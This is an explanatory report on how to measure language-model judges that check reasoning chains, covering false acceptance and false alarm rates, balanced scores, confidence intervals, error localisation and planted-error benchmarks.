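# Evaluating language-model judges as verifiers of reasoning

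## What does it mean for a language model to check reasoning?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces more of it. Given a problem, it often writes out its working before it answers. This sequence of steps, leading to an answer or conclusion, is called a reasoning chain, and the model that wrote it is the generator. A judge, or verifier, is a language model that reads the chain and returns a verdict on whether the reasoning is valid. The judge can be a different model from the generator or the same model with a new prompt.

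People use language models as judges because human marking is slow and expensive, and ordinary software cannot mark an argument written in prose. Researchers use the verdicts in benchmarks, for example, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of machine-written proofs, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each proof in full and finish with the word "correct" or "incorrect". If a proof dismissed a non-obvious step as trivial, the judge was to assume that the model that wrote the proof could not derive that step.

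Developers also filter training data this way. In *LegalOne* (2026), a general-purpose model scored legal training examples from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including the logical validity of the reasoning. The developers discarded every example that scored below 7 on any quality, which turned the graded scores into a yes-or-no verdict.

A verdict can also serve as a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a proof generator to raise that score. They needed a verifier that could read the argument because a proof has no final number to check against an answer key. Developers also use models to oversee other models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors reading a model's chain of thought (its reasoning chain) did far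 better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

### One fraction, three questions

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It strikes out the 6 on top and the 6 below, and writes 1/4.

Is the final answer right? Yes, and anyone with an answer key can confirm it without reading the working.

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because striking out a shared digit is not division. The same step turns 16/62 into 1/2, when the true value is 8/31. A valid chain would divide the numerator and denominator of 16/64 by 16, which also gives 1/4.

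Nobody can tell from the text alone whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The model may have seen 16/64 = 1/4 many times in training, recalled the answer, and then added the step of striking out the 6s. It could also have recalled the answer and then written a correct division of the numerator and denominator by 16. That chain would be valid, but it would not show how the model reached the answer.

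The rest of this report is about step validity. A chain is valid if it contains no false or unsupported step under the stated marking rules, regardless of its final answer. Researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean the match between a chain's text and the model's inner process, but *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, uses the word for a kind of validity: it calls a step faithful when the documents support it.

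The phrase "under the stated marking rules" matters because the same chain can be valid under one set of rules and invalid under another. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told human markers to look for four kinds of fault in solutions with right answers: missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations, and misunderstood concepts or problems. Striking out the 6s fails because it misapplies a rule. But the markers were allowed to overlook minor errors that did not affect the final answer, and a stricter marker would call some of those chains invalid.

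### How often a right answer comes with a bad step

If a right answer came with a bad step only in curiosities like 16/64, an answer key would be enough for problems that have one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of how often the two occur together in solutions by Minerva, Google's 2022 model for mathematics and science. Minerva's developers scored it by final answers but worried that this missed bad reasoning, so they also checked some of the working by hand. They took 100 questions from MATH, a collection of school and competition problems, with 20 at each of five difficulty levels, and checked one answer per question from the 62-billion-parameter version.

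About 8% of Minerva's correct answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. The samples are small. The published rates are all multiples of five percentage points, as they would be if each level contributed 20 correct answers, so the 30% probably represents six flawed solutions. The 8% average gives more weight to easy problems because Minerva got more of them right.

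Correct answers with faulty reasoning were more common when Minerva made repeated attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at problems where its most common answer was wrong but a single attempt out of 256 reached the correct one. They estimated that 30% of those correct answers had faulty reasoning, which is roughly what one would expect when a model has 256 chances to get the answer by luck. Wang and colleagues later checked newer open models from the Llama and Qwen families and found correct answers with flawed reasoning for every model, problem set and sampling method they tried.

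Checking reasoning by hand is slow, and markers disagree. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems. iGSM keeps a complete record of which quantities in each problem depend on which others, so a second program can mark a solution step by step. In one example, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 of one organ (the ileum) and 21 of another (salivary glands), the marsh has 21 manatees, and the solver must find the number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching 23.

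The program makes four checks:

- Every name that a step uses must have a definition earlier in the chain.
- Each step must use exactly the inputs that the problem's map prescribes.
- The arithmetic must be right.
- The chain must end by defining the quantity the question asked for.

The check on inputs catches errors like the 16/64 one, in which a wrong step gives the right number. To find the organs per manatee, a solver should add ilea and salivary glands, 18 + 21. A chain that instead adds ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh also computes 18 + 21. The program marks that chain invalid because the number of manatees only happens to equal the number of salivary glands per manatee.

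Puduppully and colleagues trained generators from scratch on only valid chains, for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested the generators on longer problems. At 15 operations, 20 of 4,047 correct answers (0.5%) came with an invalid chain. This rose to 256 of 3,410 (7.5%) at 20 operations and 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) on the hardest problems, which had 23 operations.

None of those 750 flawed chains had an arithmetic error. The program could not parse 352 of them, for instance because a step used a symbol that the chain never defined, and another 14 had faults in how they referred to or ordered their quantities. The remaining 384 showed no internal faults and failed only on comparison with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong input or the result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error.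 Someone who cares more about bad reasoning than garbled notation might count only the 384, which lowers the share to about 16%.

There are good reasons not to apply the 31.6% figure to commercial systems. The generators had only 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against direct extrapolation. Arithmetic modulo 23 also produces many zeros, which hide mistakes. The study still shows that a model can reach right answers through invalid chains even when it has never seen an invalid chain in training, and that this happens more often as problems get harder than those in the training set. The share stayed between 29% and 32% across three training runs.

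For full-sized models, the findings depend heavily on what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning chains that contained an error but reached the right answer, and the error broke the argument for the answer in only two of them.

### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false positive"

A chain of reasoning is valid or invalid, and a judge accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes, shown here with the two ways of simplifying 16/64.

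| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid chain** (divide top and bottom by 16) | correct acceptance | false alarm |
| **Invalid chain** (strike out the 6s) | false acceptance | detection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid chains that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of valid chains that it rejects. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, and neither means much alone. For example, a judge that accepts everything has a false alarm rate of zero. Different ways of combining the two rates into a single score can rank the same judges differently.

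Researchers call both of these the "false positive rate", depending on what they count as a positive. If the positive verdict is "this is correct", a false positive is a bad chain that the judge accepts. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), where models judged whether programs met their requirements, uses the term this way, as does *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges. Shao and colleagues mean the same thing when they complain of high false-positive rates in models that pass plainly flawed proofs.

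Other researchers treat the judge as an error detector, much like a medical test for disease. A positive verdict then means the judge reported an error, and a false positive is a sound chain that the judge rejected. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in chains of moral reasoning, asked models to find them, and measured the false-positive rate on the clean chains. A rate of 20% in this sense means that the judge rejected one sound chain in five. In the code-review sense, it would mean that the judge accepted one faulty program in five. To avoid confusion, this report uses "false acceptance" for accepting faulty work and "false alarm" for rejecting sound work, and converts each source's figures to match.

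The Minerva check needs a conversion of its own. Lewkowycz and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues after them, call a right answer with flawed working a "false positive". That fits the "this is correct" convention if one thinks of the answer key as a very crude judge, which accepts any chain that ends in the right place. But they divide by the number of *right answers*, where a false acceptance rate divides by the number of *invalid chains*. The counts that Puduppully and colleagues published allow both calculations, and the results can be far apart:

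| Operations in the problem | Invalid chains (of 4,096) | Of these, with a right answer | False acceptance rate of the answer key | Share of right answers with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49 | 20 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 810 | 256 | 32% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,361 | 750 | 32% | 31.6% |

The near-match in the bottom row is a coincidence. Going down the table, the answer key accepts about the same share of invalid chains (though the 41% is based on only 49 chains), while the generator writes many more of them. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% therefore comes almost entirely from the change in the generator's output. The counts of invalid chains are slightly low, because the checking program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. At 20 operations, it passed 132 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 124 of which had multiplied the wrong pairs together.

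*GRACE* reports that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. This is the false acceptance rate for the answer key. It is not comparable to Minerva's 8%, which is the share of chains with right answers that had faulty reasoning. A language-model judge that only works out the answer for itself and compares it with the chain's answer would pass these chains too.

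## How should a judge's yes-or-no verdicts be scored?

Suppose researchers give a judge 100 valid reasoning chains and 100 corrupted ones, each made by planting an error in a valid chain. The judge accepts 90 of the valid chains and 30 of the corrupted ones. Its false alarm rate is 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 30%. Its detection rate, the share of invalid chains it rejects, is 70%.

People who compare judges usually want a single score. The table shows the common ones, where d is the detection rate, a is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate (the share of chains in the set that are invalid).

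| Score | Formula | In the example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts = b·d + (1 − b)(1 − a) | 0.80 | how far the result depends on the mix of chains |
| Detection rate | d = rejected invalid chains ÷ all invalid chains | 0.70 | every false alarm |
| False acceptance rate | 1 − d | 0.30 | every false alarm |
| False alarm rate | a = rejected valid chains ÷ all valid chains | 0.10 | every missed error |
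| Balanced accuracy | (d + 1 − a) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Net discrimination (Youden's J) | d − a | 0.60 | whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Harmonic mean of the two class accuracies | 2d(1 − a) ÷ (d + 1 − a) | 0.79 | which class is the weak one, and where chance lies |
| Area under the ROC curve | chance that an invalid chain gets a higher error score than a valid one | needs graded scores | how the judge does at the threshold it really uses |

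Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree here only because the set has as many valid chains as corrupted ones.

When a judge is used to compare generators, its net discrimination (J) is the fraction of the true gap between them that remains in its rejection rates. Suppose one generator writes invalid chains 20% of the time and another 40%. The judge rejects a share d·b + a(1 − b) of each generator's chains, where b is the share that are invalid. For this judge, whose J is 0.60, that comes to 22% and 34%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Someone who knows both of the judge's error rates can solve the formula for b to correct a measured score. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J for this reason, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2 and always ranks judges the same way.

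Their recommendation works better for people comparing generators than for people who must act on each verdict. In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has higher net discrimination (0.61 to 0.49). A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed violation does less harm than four false alarms.

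To compute the area under the ROC curve, researchers need the judge to report how confident it is that the chain contains an error, say from 0 to 100. They pick a threshold for rejection, calculate the detection rate and the false alarm rate, then repeat with other thresholds. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate gives the ROC curve. The area under it is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that gives every invalid chain a higher score than every valid one. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one point besides the curve's two endpoints, and joining that point to them with straight lines gives an area equal to the balanced accuracy.

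*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) reports both kinds of score for eight judges, which read 237 physics solutions without seeing the correct answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 and an area under the curve of 0.70, so its confidence scores held somewhat more information than its verdicts. However, the area averages over thresholds that nobody may want to use. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), models that checked for unsafe or made-up content had good overall accuracy but false alarm rates of 15% and 17%. The study also examined how much they could detect under a fixed limit on false alarms.

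### Judges that always give the same verdict

A judge that rejects everything detects 100% of the corrupted chains, 30 percentage points higher than the judge in the example, so it would rank first on a test made only of corrupted chains. The test needs valid chains to reveal the problem, however many corrupted chains it includes, because only a valid chain can produce a false alarm.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest detection rate, 97%, but it also rejected 92% of the valid chains, so its net discrimination was 0.05. Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked third on detection with 73% but rejected only 4% of valid chains. Its net discrimination was 0.69, the highest of the eight judges.

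A change to the prompt can likewise look like an improvement when the judge is scored only on buggy programs. When *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* had GPT-4o explain its verdicts on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model's false acceptance rate fell from 3.7% to zero. But its false alarm rate on correct programs rose from 36% to 74%, so net discrimination fell from 0.60 to 0.26.

Park and colleagues found that one prompt change improved the judge's ability to tell flawed chains from clean ones, while another mostly made it stricter. With a generic prompt, the judge caught 31% of chains with an omitted step. With a prompt based on a list of error types, it caught 79%. The false alarm rate was 20% with both prompts, so net discrimination (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate) rose from 0.11 to 0.59. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the judge also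 flagged half of the clean chains, so net discrimination fell to 0.40.

Even when a test set includes valid chains, plain accuracy can mislead if one verdict is much more common than the other. A judge that calls every chain invalid scores 90% on a set where 90% of chains are invalid. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to solve mathematics problems and check their own solutions, counting a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. The table shows three of their results, and its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

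| Model and test | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 29 | 97% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AIME 2024 | 6 of 7 | 19 of 23 | 33% | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH500 | 385 of 385 | 100 of 115 | 80% | 0.13 |

On 30 competition problems, the 8B model got 29 verdicts right by rejecting every solution it had written. The 70B model got only 10 right on the same problems, but neither model could tell its good solutions from its bad ones. On the easier MATH500 problems, the 70B model was 80% accurate, like the judge in the worked example, but accepting every solution would have been 77% accurate.

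Balanced accuracy and net discrimination expose all three. But they give both classes equal weight, no matter how few chains one contains, so half of the 8B model's balanced accuracy on AIME comes from a single verdict.

### Three scores called F1

In most of machine learning, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If "invalid" is the positive verdict, recall is the detection rate and precision is the share of rejected chains that are invalid. The formula simplifies to 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts detections, FP false alarms and FN false acceptances. It leaves out valid chains that the judge accepts.

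F1 therefore depends on which verdict one calls positive. For the judge in the worked example, F1 is 0.78 with "invalid" as positive and 0.82 with "valid" as positive. If the same judge grades 900 valid chains and 100 invalid ones with the same error rates, the two scores become 0.54 and 0.93.

Several benchmarks of reasoning judges define "F1" differently, as the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the first error, if any, in each. They chose this F1 to penalise both judges that find fault everywhere and judges that find none. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still uses this definition. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of step-by-step solutions to olympiad problems,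 calls the same quantity "balanced F1" to avoid confusion.

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracies on correct and flawed solutions, does not change with the base rate. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time scores very low. On Hard2Verify's task of identifying the first error, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 49.4 out of 100 and a balanced F1 of 2.5. These scores imply class accuracies of roughly 98% and 1%. The 1% is almost certainly the share of flawed solutions in which it found the error, since weaker judges in this benchmark tended to call everything correct.

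The drawback of the harmonic mean is that random guessing has no fixed score. A judge that rejects half of all chains at random gets 0.50, and one that rejects 90% at random gets 0.18. The harmonic mean can also rank judges differently from net discrimination. A judge that accepts 95% of valid chains and detects 50% of invalid ones has a net discrimination of 0.45 and a harmonic mean of 0.66. A judge with 70% on both has a lower net discrimination, 0.40, but a higher harmonic mean, 0.70.

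### How far to trust an accepted chain

Someone who uses a judge to filter reasoning chains wants to know what fraction of the accepted chains are valid. That fraction depends on both the judge's two error rates and the fraction of the generator's chains that are valid before filtering.

Out of all chains, a share 1 − b are valid, and the judge accepts 1 − a of those. A share b are invalid, and the judge accepts 1 − d of those. So:

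share of accepted chains that are valid = (1 − b)(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − b)(1 − a) + b(1 − d)]

For the judge in the example, 1 − a is 0.9 and 1 − d is 0.3. If 10% of chains are invalid, the formula gives 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.03), or 96%. If 90% are invalid, it gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%.

Odds make this calculation easier to do mentally. This judge is three times as likely to accept a valid chain as an invalid one (0.9 versus 0.3), so an acceptance triples the odds that the chain is valid. Odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3.

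*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to define a score called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share that were correct before filtering. Even with a good judge, filtering helps little when the generator is nearly always right. The judge in the example gains 6 points when 10% of chains are invalid, 25 points when half are, and 15 points when 90% are.

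Lu and colleagues tested the score's predictions on 144 pairings of generator and judge. The generator kept writing solutions until the judge accepted one, for up to ten attempts. The predicted gain tracked the actual gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Models that were better at solving problems tended to be more accurate judges, but they did not tend to gain more from judging their own solutions. Like Zhao and colleagues, Lu and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct.

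Repeated attempts create another difficulty, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyzes for a verifier that accepts every correct solution and a small share of wrong ones. If that share is 5% and the generator solves a problem 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted solutions are wrong. When the first acceptance follows a long run of rejections, the problem is probably one of these hard ones, so a late acceptance deserves less trust than an early one. This is consistent with the high share of faulty reasoning among the Minerva answers that appeared only once in 256 attempts.

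### False alarms when a judge checks each step

Some judges read a chain one step at a time and reject it if any step looks wrong. Each sound step is then another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a sound step with probability s, and its errors are independent, it rejects a valid chain of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps (s = 5%) rejects 46% of valid 12-step chains and 79% of valid 30-step chains. To reject no more than 5% of the 12-step chains, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 230.

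False alarms also inflate the detection rate. If a judge never flags the one bad step in a corrupted 12-step chain but flags each of the other 11 steps independently with probability 5%, it still rejects the chain 43% of the time, and each rejection counts as a detection.

Real judges' errors are not independent. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44% of the wrongly flagged steps inherited the flag from an earlier wrongly flagged step. One run of 18 flagged steps began with a true statement about sums of consecutive integers, which the checker rejected after looking up a similar but different claim. This clustering lowers the number of chains affected. If a judge flags 5% of sound steps, it could reject as few as 5% of valid 12-step chains (if the flags all fall in the same few chains) or as many as 60% (if no chain gets more than one).

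*The Answer Is Not the Argument* also had its judges check chains step by step, with later steps hidden. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 82% of valid chains this way, while Fable 5 rejected only 3%, slightly less than when it read each chain whole. The build-up is therefore a serious problem only for a judge that often misjudges single steps. Average balanced accuracy across the eight judges fell from 0.64 to 0.61, though some of that drop may come from hiding the later steps.

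### How much the numbers could be off by

The 10% false alarm rate in the example comes from 10 errors in 100 chains, and another 100 chains would probably give a different number. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion p out of n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives 4.1% to 15.9%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting errors of this kind with every evaluation result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the formula is unreliable for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

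[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a judge makes 10 errors in 100 verdicts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true error rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the normal approximation gives 4.1% to 15.9%. With a sample this small, the choice of formula matters less than the width of the interval, since both intervals include error rates as low as 6% and as high as 15%.

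The choice of confidence interval matters a great deal when a judge makes no errors. Suppose a judge catches all of 24 invalid chains. The textbook interval has zero width, which implies that the judge never misses one. The Wilson interval extends up to a false acceptance rate of 14%. The wider interval is more reasonable because a judge that misses one invalid chain in ten would still catch 24 in a row about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴).

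**Comparing two judges.** When two judges score the same chains, a paired test (McNemar's test) compares them using only the chains on which they disagree, since the others don't show which judge is better. Suppose judge A detects 70 of 100 corrupted chains and judge B detects 78 of the same 100. If B caught everything A caught plus eight more, the disagreements split 8 to 0. If the judges were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time, as often as eight coin tosses all land the same way. If B caught 20 chains that A missed and A caught 12 that B missed, the difference is still eight points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Treating the results as separate samples ignores this distinction and gives an interval for the difference of −4 to +20 points in both cases, so B may be no better. Readers can't distinguish the two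 cases if a paper reports only the detection rates.

Miller gives the general version. The variance of the difference between two averages is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)] ÷ n

and the covariance is usually positive, because models tend to find the same questions hard. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance without any new data. The method works equally well for one judge under two prompts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash that a wrong answer was correct changed its verdict from reject to accept on 16 of 82 flawed chains, and never the other way. This was the smallest shift of any judge in the experiment, but 16 to 0 is not plausibly luck.

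The 237 chains in that study came from three generators each answering the same 79 questions. Chains about the same question share its difficulty, so they carry less information than 237 unrelated chains would. If the three chains for each question always got the same verdict, the study would effectively have 79 observations, and the true standard error would be √3, or about 1.7, times the naive one. The researchers therefore used a cluster bootstrap, in which they drew 79 questions at random with replacement, took all the chains belonging to each, recalculated every score, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each score is its confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were picked, but it doesn't show how a ninth judge would do.

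Miller's alternative formula adds the correlations within each group to the usual standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times larger. Bowyer and colleagues found that even this formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and they suggest Bayesian models instead. Many evaluations seem to neglect these points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also resamples whole questions, cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now does paired and clustered comparisons.

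Repeated verdicts on the same chain are also clustered. Park and colleagues asked for five verdicts on each of 50 chains per condition. The repeats reduce the noise in each chain's result, but the 250 verdicts in each condition are still evidence about only 50 chains. Miller argues that setting the judge's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero is no substitute for repeats, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation from question to question.

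### What naming the faulty step adds

A judge that rejects a corrupted chain gets credit even if it objected to a sound step. Localisation removes that credit by requiring the judge to name the first false step. The eight judges in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* rejected 62% of invalid chains on average but named the right step in only 26%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on the actions of tool-using AI agents, found a smaller gap for its strongest judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error 65.8% of the time.

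A judge can also name the right step by luck, more often when chains are short or when it rejects a lot of them. The usual correction is

skill = (L − C) ÷ (1 − C)

where L is the share of invalid chains in which the judge named the right step and C is the share it would get by rejecting the same chains and picking a step at random. For the physics judges, L was 0.26 and C about 0.08, so their skill was 0.20. One might think they deserve credit for near misses. Counting a flag within one step of the error as correct raises L to 0.37, but it raises C to 0.21, and the skill stays at 0.20.

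Picking a step at random is a weak baseline if errors tend to occur in the same place. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents doing scientific work, 68% of first errors occurred at the first step. Always guessing that step is therefore right 68% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random guess. A judge that found 70% of the errors would have a skill of 0.68 against random guessing but only 0.06 against always guessing the first step. Zheng and colleagues report that errors in ProcessBench also cluster in the early steps, so a fair test there should include both the best fixed guess and a random one.

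Requiring the judge to locate the error also changes what the benchmark "F1" means. In ProcessBench and in Hard2Verify's error-naming task, a judge gets credit on a flawed solution only if it names the right step. Pandit and colleagues nonetheless take 50 as the score for random guessing. A random judge might toss a coin to accept or reject a ten-step chain and, if it rejects, pick a step at random. It would be right on 50% of valid chains and 5% of invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 27.5 and a balanced F1 of 9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, had a balanced F1 of 37 on this task. Pandit and colleagues describe that as significantly below random guessing, but it is well above what guessing would achieve.

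A perfect score may be impossible because experts disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Human physicists and a pair of AI models checked the physics chains separately, and where both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time (chance would give 15%). Counting only the 19 chains where the physicists, the AI models and the final label all agreed raised the judges' average localisation from 0.26 to 0.38. Those chains probably had more obvious errors, so unclear labels may explain only part of the rise.

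## How often do judges accept reasoning with a planted error?

To measure how often a judge accepts bad reasoning, researchers need chains of reasoning that they know are invalid. They can make one by taking a chain whose steps people or software have verified, changing or deleting one part, and recording where they made the change. They keep the original chain as a control.

Suppose a solver starts from 3x + 5 = 20, subtracts 5 to get 3x = 15, and divides by 3 to get x = 5. Changing the middle step to "add 5 to get 3x = 25" plants an error at a known place. A judge that can check algebra should reject this version and accept the original. If it rejects both, it probably didn't detect the error.

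Researchers also have to decide whether to change the steps after the error. If they leave x = 5 in place, the chain still ends in the right answer but contradicts itself. If they carry the error forward, the chain ends in 25/3, and a judge could reject it for the wrong answer without reading the steps.

### One rewritten step

Mittal and Arike (2026) built the corrupted chains in *C2-Faith* from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled each step. They kept 450 solutions with a good label on every step and a median length of 13 steps. In each solution, they picked a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it no longer followed from the steps before. The model could flip an operation, swap two quantities, add an unwarranted assumption or apply the wrong rule, but the new step had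 to sound plausible. All the other steps stayed the same.

In the simpler of two tests, the judge read the chain up to the rewritten step and said whether that step followed. It also judged the original step this way, which gives the false alarm rate. All three judges were 2025 models.

| Judge | Detection rate | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
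| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 29.6% | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 17.3% | 11.4% | 0.71 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 missed the fewest errors but also rejected almost three in ten sound steps, so it ranks last on net discrimination (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate). OpenAI's o4-mini caught nearly as many errors and raised about a third as many false alarms. The difference in their detection rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

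o4-mini caught 93% of the rewrites that changed only a number and 95% of those that changed an operator such as a plus sign, but only 81% of the 37 steps that the rewriting model had reworded more heavily. The steps it wrongly accepted also contained fewer mathematical symbols on average. Errors in prose seem harder for it to catch than errors in formulas, though 37 steps is a small sample.

### The whole chain at once

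Someone who uses a judge in practice doesn't know which step to ask about. In their harder test, Mittal and Arike showed the judges the whole chain and asked for the first step that did not follow, if any.

| Judge | Corrupted chains flagged | Untouched chains flagged | Net discrimination | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 0.54 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 0.39 | 55.8% |
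| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 0.34 | 57.6% |

The detection rates look similar to those for single steps, but the false alarm rates are far higher. GPT-4.1 accepted only 45% of the valid original chains, so it judged both chains in a pair correctly between 34% and 45% of the time.

We would expect a judge to reject more valid chains as they get longer, because it has more steps to object to, but the observed increase is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each judge wrongly rejected steps independently at its single-step rate, GPT-4.1 would reject 79% of valid 13-step chains and DeepSeek-V3.1 would reject 99%.

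The prompts may also have contributed. The published versions include the solution's steps but not the problem, so a step that uses a fact from the problem can look unsupported. This would mostly affect the opening steps, which the single-step test left out. It would also help explain why all three judges tended to name a step that came too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike attribute this to judges stopping at the first step that looks suspicious. Either way, the 40% to 55% false alarm rates probably overstate how often these models would reject sound work if they could see the problem.

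The judges named the right step in 56% to 68% of corrupted chains. Picking one of 13 steps at random would succeed about 8% of the time, so they clearly found many of the errors. But they pointed to the wrong step in roughly a third of the corrupted chains they flagged.

### Missing steps and missing premises

A chain can also fail because steps are missing. Mittal and Arike tested this by deleting 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each chain. They then asked the judges to score how much of the necessary reasoning was present on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are there and 4 means all of them are.

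With 70% of the middle steps deleted, o4-mini gave the chains an average score of 2.9, GPT-4.1 gave 3.0 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 3.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave three-quarters of these chains a 3 or a 4. The deletion removes less than 70% of the whole chain, because the start and end stay. For example, a 13-step chain loses six of its eight middle steps and keeps seven steps in all.

For comparison, GPT-4.1 also scored the same chains when given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Its average was then 2.2, about 0.8 points lower than without this information. No human checked these reference scores, and some solutions remain valid without a routine step. Still, the scores given without this information barely reflected how much the deletions damaged the solutions. Their rank correlation with the reference scores was at most 0.33, and it was zero for DeepSeek-V3.1 at the lightest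 deletion level.

One likely reason for the generous scores is that a judge supplies the missing premise itself. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of artificial logic problems. Rule 5 of one problem states that if "Operational" and "Dispensers" both hold, then "Controlled" holds. QwQ-32B concluded "Controlled" from those two facts without citing Rule 5. The two facts alone do not imply the conclusion, but several model judges passed the step.

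Wu and colleagues' formal checker rejected the reasoning with the planted error. The checker uses a language model only to translate each step into logical notation. A theorem prover then tests whether the conclusion follows from the cited premises. The prover uses only the premises it receives, so it cannot fill in a missing rule.

Whether the judges were wrong here depends on the marking standard. The problem included rule 5, so a lenient marker might call this a sound inference with an incomplete citation, but a marker who requires each step to follow from what it cites would fail it.

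Model judges can also reject valid steps. In another solution, one step correctly concluded "not infected" from three premises: either "research team" or "medicinal plant" is true, "research team" implies "not infected", and "medicinal plant" implies "not infected". DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected the step, apparently because it combined several inferences. When the same model only translated the step for the theorem prover, the prover confirmed that the step was valid.

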